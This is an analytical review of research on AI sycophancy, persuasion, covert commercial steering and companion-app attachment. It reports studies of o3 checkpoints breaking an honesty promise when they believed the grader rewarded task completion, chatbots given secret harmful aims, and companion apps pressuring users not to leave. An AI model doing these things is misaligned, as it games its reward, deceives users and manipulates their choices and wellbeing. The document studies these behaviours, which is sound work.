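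Experiments can avoid some of these problems by controlling which replies each person receives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), some participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that took their side, while others talked to one that didn't. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

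Participants were assigned to the chatbots at random, so generous raters can't explain the difference. The experiments measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, and some of them may have apologised later. But users also give a thumbs-up straight after a conversation. A company that compared these two chatbots in a short A/B test would have picked the sycophantic one, and would have had no data on the other person in the quarrel.

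### Whether a model aims at its score

This evidence concerns incentives and effects, and leaves open whether a trained model has intent in the thin sense that its behaviour depends on what earns a reward. A model with a habit of pleasing people and a model that adjusts its answers to whatever earns a high rating can give identical answers as long as pleasing people is rewarded.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training, and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly. They instilled these beliefs by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, rather than stating them in a prompt, which a capable model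 may recognise as a test.

A model that learns that its grader likes double quotation marks in code might use them because it assumes users like them too. To rule this out, the researchers made two copies of each model. The documents for one copy said that the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and the documents for the other said the reverse. If both copies follow the grader's preference, they can't be doing it to please users. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

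They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership, with no grader, the results changed comparatively little over training.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. This time the documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

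| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be very honest, but mostly when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. In some cases it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning, then did what the grader would reward.

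This doesn't show that ChatGPT manipulates anyone. OpenAI never released the intermediate versions tested, the tasks involved coding, and that training run rewarded ability, not being liked. Højmark and colleagues warn that the tendency may depend heavily on context. A model might reason about its grader when it writes code but rely on ordinary habits of pleasing people when it chats.

But the result makes it harder to assume that a model trained on a score only picks up habits and never comes to pursue the score itself. When the score is a thumbs-up, the user is also the grader, so a model that sided with its grader would put the user's rating ahead of the user's interests. The same method could test for this in a chatbot. One copy would learn that users upvote praise but are better off with criticism, and the other that they upvote criticism but are better off with praise. If each copy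 gave users what they would upvote, it would be pursuing approval even when that left users worse off, whether or not anyone at the company had intended this.

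## How far can deliberate optimisation move beliefs and choices?

Training on approval can produce manipulation by accident. Experiments in which researchers set out to change people's minds give an idea of what a company could do on purpose. OpenAI or Google might achieve more, because they could learn from far more conversations than any researcher. But researchers pay people to sit down and discuss a subject, so their results may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use.

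### Training a chatbot to persuade

In the largest of these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, the models moved people's ratings by an average of 9.4 points. GPT-4o moved them 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, which gives some support to Rosenberg's comparison with salespeople.

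The researchers then used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change the person's belief. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the highest-scoring one. The table compares this with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies, open Llama models | 2.3 |
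| Reward model picks the replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training the model to imitate the most persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | 3.5 |

Picking the replies that a reward model scored highest raised the smaller Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. This is direct evidence of an optimisation advantage, and it didn't require anyone to work out why a reply was persuasive. The gain was smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their replies vary less, which leaves less to choose from.

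A company could go further than the researchers, who chose among replies to a single prompt and went through the process only once. It could also choose among prompts, train the chatbot on the scores, and repeat the process. But the researchers had ratings of each person's belief before and after the chat, which a company would have to ask for or guess. Choices are easier to optimise for than beliefs, because a company already records clicks, purchases and renewals.

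The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's ordinary work on GPT-4o, which may not have been aimed at persuasiveness. The version of 27 March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than a version of about the same size from the previous August, a larger gain than the researchers' deliberate attempt produced. The March version has the same date as GG, the flattering version OpenAI went back to after withdrawing HH.

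Personalisation added no more than one point in any test, which counts against Calo's fear that firms will find each person's weaknesses. But the models had only a short questionnaire and the person's explanation of their view, not years of private chats.

Chatbots were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with checkable claims, but the more claims they made, the less accurate they tended to be. When the researchers told the March GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

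### Newer models, and how long the effects last

More recent models are more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions, even though the debaters had picked the issues and spent weeks preparing. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it answered in under a second with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54.

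The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21p.

The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up, so accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and runs the model. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it, but that instructing them to give only accurate information greatly reduced their power to promote one. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Such safeguards protect users from outsiders who want to misuse a model, but the company can remove them.

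Most of the effect of a single conversation wears off. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their later experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. The effect of repeated exposure matters more for a chatbot, which may talk to the same person the next day, than for a fundraiser who may never meet them again.

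### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that results like these have not carried over to the real world, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI and there is no evidence that it is working for them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that real influence is harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. However, a campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot, while an AI company's users already do.

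The experiment closest to a company steering its own users produced a very small effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 registered voters used an everyday assistant built by the researchers for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The others used the ordinary assistant, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on that subject.

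Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the steering version had seen it mention basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, 40% never saw a mention. But this explains only part of the gap. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did see one, the average effect on them was still only 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. A passing remark that has to sound natural evidently persuades people much less than an argument does.

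A company that pushed harder would risk exposure. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which would make regulation easier and a backlash more likely.

This is the best evidence against the worry, at least for political opinions. One limit is that the researchers used one fixed set of instructions, whereas a company could test many. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations takes 16 / 0.034², or about 14,000 people per version, which is very few for a large chatbot. But the company would also have to keep asking its users about basic income, and they might question its reasons for asking.

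Second, the experiment tested a subject that users rarely raise. People often ask chatbots what to buy and what to do, and the chatbot can then make a recommendation without having to introduce the subject.

### Steering what people buy and do

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue "sponsored", so these books were no worse on average than the rest. To measure how well people detected the promotion, they asked which books the system had promoted and calculated how many of the answers were right, giving a score of zero to anyone who had noticed nothing.

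| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

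About 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance, so the persuasive chatbot added about 41 percentage points and the one that hid its purpose added about 21. Hiding the persuasion roughly halved its effect, which fits with the weak result for basic income, but 21 points is still a large effect. The stakes were low, since a reader with no strong preference loses little by taking a different novel.

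In an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for a range of everyday tasks, such as planning meals. For some of them, the chatbot's answers included ads for products matched to a profile it had built from their chats. About half of those whose answers carried a "Sponsored" label still noticed no ads. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but they called the practice manipulative when they learned about it.

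Each version had only about 30 users, and the models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are old. Still, if people prefer the answers with hidden ads, a company that checks its ratings won't see a problem. Two of the researchers recall in Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* that some participants said they had completely "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot.

Advice can also serve a hidden purpose without mentioning a product. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, careers and investing. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a secret aim that could harm the user, such as making a lonely person dependent on it or getting someone to invest more. These aims roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief.

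Across all the conversations, people's ratings moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average, but in both directions, and the median change was close to zero. Some of this movement is people putting the rating slider in a slightly different place the second time. The researchers measured beliefs only straight after the chat, so the changes may not have lasted.

### Manipulative tactics and results

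Two experiments suggest that searching a chatbot's replies for manipulative language would miss much of its influence. In the first, a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. One group talked to a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. A second group talked to a version that had the same goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that leaned towards one side.

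In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the first version contained at least one of the manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% from the second. Yet the two versions were about equally effective, with no significant difference in how many people changed their minds or agreed to sign a petition. Both were more effective than the cards. Explicit instructions to manipulate helped in a few cases, such as getting people to switch supplements. But in general, a company that banned the tactics and kept the hidden goal would lose little of its influence.

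Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. A chatbot may turn to these appeals when someone is already resisting, so the result doesn't prove that they backfire.

Results also varied by subject and country. Gemini had the most influence over investments and the least over health, where its built-in caution may have made its responses duller. People in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States on most measures. A company that tested its chatbot for manipulation only on American voters would learn little about how it affects Indian investors.

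Shen and colleagues ran several existing methods for detecting manipulation on their 1,035 conversations, and almost none of the scores were related to how much people's beliefs changed. Asking a language model to predict a person's new rating worked better, with correlations of about 0.4 between predicted and actual changes. The researchers want to use such predictions to audit chatbots. But the 2025 experiments used a model that predicts belief change as a reward model, so a company could use the same tool to make its chatbot more persuasive.

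### Whether people discount a biased source

The book experiment offers little evidence that people protect themselves by giving less weight to a source they know has an interest in persuading them. A warning and clear labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports a similar result for a model's nationality. Participants said they had more human-like trust in a model they believed was American, but their attitudes changed just as much when they thought it came from elsewhere.

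People may be less guarded with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

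These are mostly low-stakes questions, and people may be more careful about a mortgage. They may also become suspicious if a scandal gives them reason to. But knowing that they are talking to a company's product does not seem to be enough to make them wary.

### Which changes of mind count as harm

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes voice conversations in which even a model with no instruction to take a side changed people's opinions compared with a control group. If every such change were harmful, no chatbot could safely discuss politics, so there has to be some way to tell good influence from bad.

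*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same poll again. The study drew 65 proposals from earlier polls and had 4,088 Americans discuss them with one of six chatbots, which were not instructed to persuade. The researchers then compared the average change in participants' views on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

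The changes in people's opinions with the chatbots were positively correlated with those in the polls, which is mildly reassuring about how ordinary chatbots influence people. A control group that discussed travel showed no such pattern. Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. The researchers suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, since a chatbot may agree with people where a fellow citizen would argue, but they didn't test this.

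The advantage of this standard is that people only have to agree on a fair way of reaching an answer, not on the answer itself. But a chatbot could move opinion in the same direction as a poll by different means, or in the opposite direction because it had better information. The method also needs a recent poll on the subject, and nobody holds polls on users' personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner.

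A benchmark based on averages could also miss deliberate steering. The assistant in the basic-income experiment covertly argued with everybody, pushing supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Their changes would partly cancel out, so the average might show almost no effect. On Susser and colleagues' account, hidden influence can be manipulation even when it leads to a good decision, so a company would need to examine how its chatbot changes minds as well as the result.

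For personal choices, a more direct test is whether people stand by them after learning about the steering. Salvi and colleagues tested this by offering readers a dollar in exchange for their book, both before and after telling them which books were sponsored. Only about a third wanted to keep their book before the disclosure, and persuasion did not clearly change that share. After the disclosure, the share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had wanted their book changed their minds. Most stood by their choice, but a company that never discloses the steering will not find out which users would have chosen differently.

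Hewitt and colleagues suggest paying special attention to changes that "materially benefit the company making the model". A change in users' views on basic income is a doubtful case, since AI companies have shown an interest in it but so have many other people. A clearer case is a chatbot that persuades lonely users that AI can give them emotional support, because the company gains directly when they believe this.

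## What changes when the product is a relationship?

When users become attached to a company's chatbot, the company can influence them more easily and they are less likely to leave. They also have more to fear from the company, because it can change or withdraw the chatbot they care about.

### When the company changes the partner

In February 2023, Luka removed sexual roleplay from its companion app, Replika. The Italian data protection authority had raised concerns about minors, but the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, as Boles (2026) recounts in *Chatbot attachment issues*. Users described their partner as "cold", "distant" and "a different person".

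Boles reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after a major update to each. After the Replika update, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, it rose from 20% to 33%. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

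These figures don't measure what share of users grieved. People who post on such forums tend to be heavy users, an unpopular update gives unhappy users a reason to post, and someone's choice of words isn't enough to diagnose them. De Freitas expects average users to react similarly but less strongly.

Both updates were partly protective. Luka was responding to a regulator's worries about children, and GPT-5 flattered people less. Companies need to be able to change a companion, at least to fix its flaws. But once people are attached to a flawed model, the company must either leave the flaw or hurt them by fixing it. OpenAI faced this choice when users demanded GPT-4o back. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) predicts that more companions will end or change as regulations require companies to protect vulnerable users, and says that no platform has designed a way to end these relationships.

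Attachment also makes it harder for users to leave, and the threat of leaving is their main protection against a company that treats them badly. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a small study of the protests over GPT-4o. A few users considered moving to a rival such as Gemini, but many felt that their companion existed only on OpenAI's system, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

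Suppose two chatbots would each be worth $20 a month to someone who already uses one as a companion, and losing that companion would feel as bad as losing $15 a month. The company that runs it could raise its price by up to $15, or let quality fall by as much, before this user would be better off switching. New customers have no companion to lose, so competition protects them better than it protects existing users.

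### Lange's argument

People who called the Replika update a betrayal were judging it by the norms of a personal relationship. They expected commitment, the safety to confide, and some chance of repairing the relationship after a wrong. Lange argues that these norms presuppose three conditions that friendships usually meet and companion chatbots do not.

| Condition | In a friendship | With a companion chatbot |
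|---|---|---|
| Independence: what each party contributes comes from that party, not from an outsider's specifications | Upbringing shaped your friend's character, but it is now their own | The company sets the tone, limits and style, and the chatbot improvises within them |
| Non-control: no outsider can alter at will how either party behaves | An employer or therapist can influence your friend, who can resist | The company can rewrite the chatbot's manner, and the chatbot can't resist |
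| Non-substitutability: no outsider can replace either party while the relationship carries on | Nobody can put another person in your friend's place | A new model can take over the old one's name and memories |

The last condition differs from ordinary turnover, though the two are easy to confuse. A patient whose doctor retires starts a new relationship with the next one, but when a company swaps the model behind a companion, the old relationship seems to continue with a different partner.

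Lange calls the company's position "unilateral relationship revision power". The company can rewrite how the AI behaves towards the user from outside the conversation, where the user can't confront it. Lange compares this to Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane's love. Telling Roxane the truth would correct her beliefs, but she still couldn't hold either man to those words within the relationship, because Christian didn't write them and she wasn't speaking to Cyrano.

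Lange objects to combining this power with a design that encourages users to expect what they would from a relationship. The power is not wrong in itself, since novelists have complete control over characters whom readers love and nobody objects.

First, a company that deliberately gets people to rely on it owes them something. Lange imagines a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust by following the firm's playbook. The client tells the adviser about her fears and family circumstances, and comes to depend on the adviser. The firm can't then excuse itself by saying that it never promised anything or that the contract had a disclaimer. Companion apps similarly build reliance through memory, warmth and gradual self-disclosure.

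Second, Lange thinks the firm can give clients the fair treatment and warning of changes it owes them and still do wrong. If it keeps producing deep personal trust while reserving the right to reassign the adviser or rewrite the playbook, it creates expectations that its own structure can't meet.

The conclusion is that designing companions this way is wrong, other things being equal, even if the company intends no harm and never releases a bad update. Sufficiently large benefits could justify it, but a company that profits from the expectations has a weaker claim that other considerations outweigh the wrong.

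Lange describes three consequences for the user. When an AI companion promises to be there, nobody in the conversation is bound by the promise, as a friend would be. A company holds the user's secrets but doesn't have to answer for them within the relationship. After a betrayal, nobody in the conversation can apologise, and Lange regards even reversing an update as only another product decision.

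A weaker version of the argument covers general-purpose chatbots. Lange holds that a company takes on some of the same obligations if it can foresee that people will use its assistant as a companion and does nothing to redirect them.

The first step is convincing, but the second is more doubtful. A company could bind itself to keep a companion unchanged for a year, and users would be right to rely on that promise. Lange accepts that outside constraints, such as notice before a personality change, can partly make up for what is missing. In practice, then, the complaint may be that companies have not bound themselves, rather than that they can't.

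Lange also says that a companion that users run and control on their own computers would not involve this power. But nobody in that conversation would be bound by the companion's promises either. So some of the emptiness seems to come from what chatbots lack, although Lange wants the argument to rest only on who controls them.

### The nanny

Human relationships sometimes have a third party too. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares a chatbot to a nanny. The parents hire the nanny, set the hours and duties, and can end the job, yet the nanny and the child can have a real and caring relationship. If this arrangement is acceptable, a company's control over an AI companion might be too.

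Lange, one of that paper's many authors, replies that parents control the nanny's role but not the nanny's character. They can ask for stricter bedtimes, but if they dislike the nanny's temperament, they have to hire somebody else, and the child will know the nanny has changed.

Earp and colleagues point out another difference between a child's nanny and a company's chatbot. Caring parents who can no longer afford the nanny will prepare the child for the loss because they mind how the child feels, and the nanny may mind too. A company cares about a user's welfare only when doing so is profitable, and the chatbot can't develop that concern on its own.

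The difference in motive probably matters more than the difference in control. Few people would worry about a company that could completely rewrite a companion but did so only for the user's good. Outside control of a nanny can be harmless when the person in control is on the child's side, so the comparison reassures only people who already trust the company.

Another example in the paper is a patient whose doctor is paid by an insurance company. The insurer's interests can conflict with the patient's, as a chatbot company's can with a user's. But a doctor can argue with the insurer on the patient's behalf, whereas a company can retrain a chatbot that acts against the company's interests.

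### Whether it helps that users know

Lange argues that people's expectations of a companion app come from how it treats them, whatever they believe about it. Someone who gets sympathy every evening from a partner that remembers their troubles will start to count on it. This is Lange's reply to the objection that adults know a company made these apps, so they have chosen a product, or a kind of interactive fiction, and can't complain that it isn't a friend.

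People's behaviour gives this answer some support. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe what happened when Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary tried ELIZA, the simple chatbot he created in the 1960s. She had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Knowing that a companion is a machine can make people more open with it. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 long-term users of companion apps, one of whom found it easier to confide in Replika "because she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Many of the users were wary of the company behind their app and held some things back, but they often felt uncertain or powerless about what it did with their data.

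Some people may use a chatbot as a companion without noticing. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of students showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, while only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The gap depends on how broadly the researchers defined such behaviour, since someone can thank a chatbot or tell it about a bad day without treating it as a friend.

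The reply answers the charge that companies deceive users about what a chatbot is, but it is a weaker answer to the asymmetry. Users who know they are talking to a product still don't know which version they have, what the company selected it for, or when it will change.

### Preferences that form inside the relationship

Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, who comes to love the conspiracy theories he once hated, to show how an AI can raise its score by changing the person who gives it. Kirk and colleagues argue that relationships make this more likely. In a long relationship, many of the user's preferences form during the conversations, and so does their sense of how well the chatbot is doing. A company that trains its chatbot on attached users' preferences and ratings is therefore partly measuring the effects of its own earlier choices.

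The essay calls this danger "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone planning it, but some companies are aware of the appeal of an uncritical partner. The head of Replika has asked "how can you not fall in love with that?" about something that is always there and never criticises.

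Closeness may also make people easier to persuade. Research on human relationships finds that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. Kirk and colleagues suggest that experiments on AI persuasion, which mostly use single conversations, may therefore underestimate how persuasive a companion could be. This is still a prediction, and the eight-week experiment on basic income found very little effect from repeated hidden persuasion, though it used an everyday assistant rather than a companion.

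### A trial that varied the warmth

The best evidence on how a chatbot's manner affects attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, which sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion, talked about themselves and showed interest in the user's life, while the colder ones were formal and distant.

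The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added it to the model at different strengths, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (warmest). Setting warmth this way made it hard for participants to change the model's manner through conversation.

They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

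| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot | +7.40 |
| How helpful they found it | +0.22 (could be chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.48 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

People found the chatbot most engaging, became most attached to it and wanted AI companionship most at the moderately warm setting of +0.5. The warmest version put some people off.

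A company that chose the most engaging of these five versions would also have chosen the one that most increased demand for AI companions, whether or not it meant to. Commercial chatbots are already fairly close to that setting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of about +0.3.

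The appeal of warmth faded with use. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. A company relying on first impressions would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Over time, people also felt sadder at the end of conversations, especially with the warm versions, and they felt less understood by the chatbot.

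The researchers describe this as a split between liking and wanting, which psychologists also see in addiction. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had warm personal conversations instead of cold political ones. How often people return probably reflects wanting more than liking, so a company's return rate could hold steady while people enjoyed the product less and less.

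Four weeks with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. Conversations briefly improved their mood, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). This might be because political conversations helped rather than because personal ones did harm.

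The rise of 5.83 points measures what people said they intended, not what they later did. It also compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so part of the gap could come from cold chatbots putting people off the idea. Participants used the chatbots for a few minutes a day in a supervised study, whereas heavy users may spend hours a night with a chosen partner, so the real effects on them could be larger, for better or worse.

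### What happens at goodbye

Companion apps also have a chance to influence people as they try to leave, because users sometimes say goodbye to a companion, which people don't do when they close a web page. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in about 12% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a well-being app, and in more than half of the longest ones. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving.

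The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

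The average was 37.4% for the first five apps, or 31% with Flourish included. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were pleading neglect, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physically holding the user back.

The audit doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. On Character.ai and similar apps, users create many of the characters, and a clingy or possessive one may be part of the fiction. Training on engagement could also produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it. But Flourish, a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users leave without such replies.

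The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave at once or stay up to ten minutes longer.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
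| Grabbing the user's arm (described in text) | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

De Freitas and colleagues found that hinting at something left to say increased engagement the most. They put the increase at "up to 14×", but based on average message counts, it was nearly 16 times. The extra time was about six times as long, but still less than two minutes.

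People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, several other replies made them angry enough to write back, and many were just being polite. Among the 250 people who sent at least one more message, about 43% replied courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving. When the chatbot described grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after eight o'clock. The participants were paid, had known the chatbot for 15 minutes, and knew they were talking to a machine.

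In a further experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app or criticise it to others, and needy or coercive language had the largest effect. Companies therefore have some reason to avoid the cruder tactics. But only 4% of those who stayed after the hint reacted negatively, compared with 33% after the grabbed arm. A company that tested all five tactics and dropped the ones people complained about would probably keep the hint, which was also the most effective.

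### Benefits, and how strong the bonds are

AI companions also do some people good. Earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes interviews with 21 Replika users, who reported that an AI friend eased their loneliness and was always available, though it could become addictive. Smith, Bradbury and Karney, three psychologists who study close relationships, conclude in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) that conversations with chatbots have some features of a close relationship. Chatbots can respond in ways that people find supportive and create a feeling of connection.

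HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a less encouraging study, in which Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. But people interviewed for the same study had often turned to an AI companion during loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown, so some of the distress may have led them to use the app rather than resulted from it.

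Psychologists also disagree about whether these bonds count as attachment. In attachment theory, the term covers wanting to be near someone, feeling distress when separated from them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to engage with the world. According to Harvard D3, De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. The evidence includes a study of 14 Replika users who built the app into their daily routines, and another in which users felt closer to their companion than to almost anyone they knew.

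A 2026 review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, found that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). People vary widely in how involved they become. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, although researchers often borrow the criteria for other addictions.

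The cautious view is probably right about the clinical terms, and it is a good reason not to call ordinary fondness for a chatbot an illness. But the argument about companies doesn't depend on a diagnosis. A company gains if people merely hesitate to leave, and even a few points of extra demand for companionship are valuable across many users. Because evidence is missing, it is uncertain how many people suffer serious harm.

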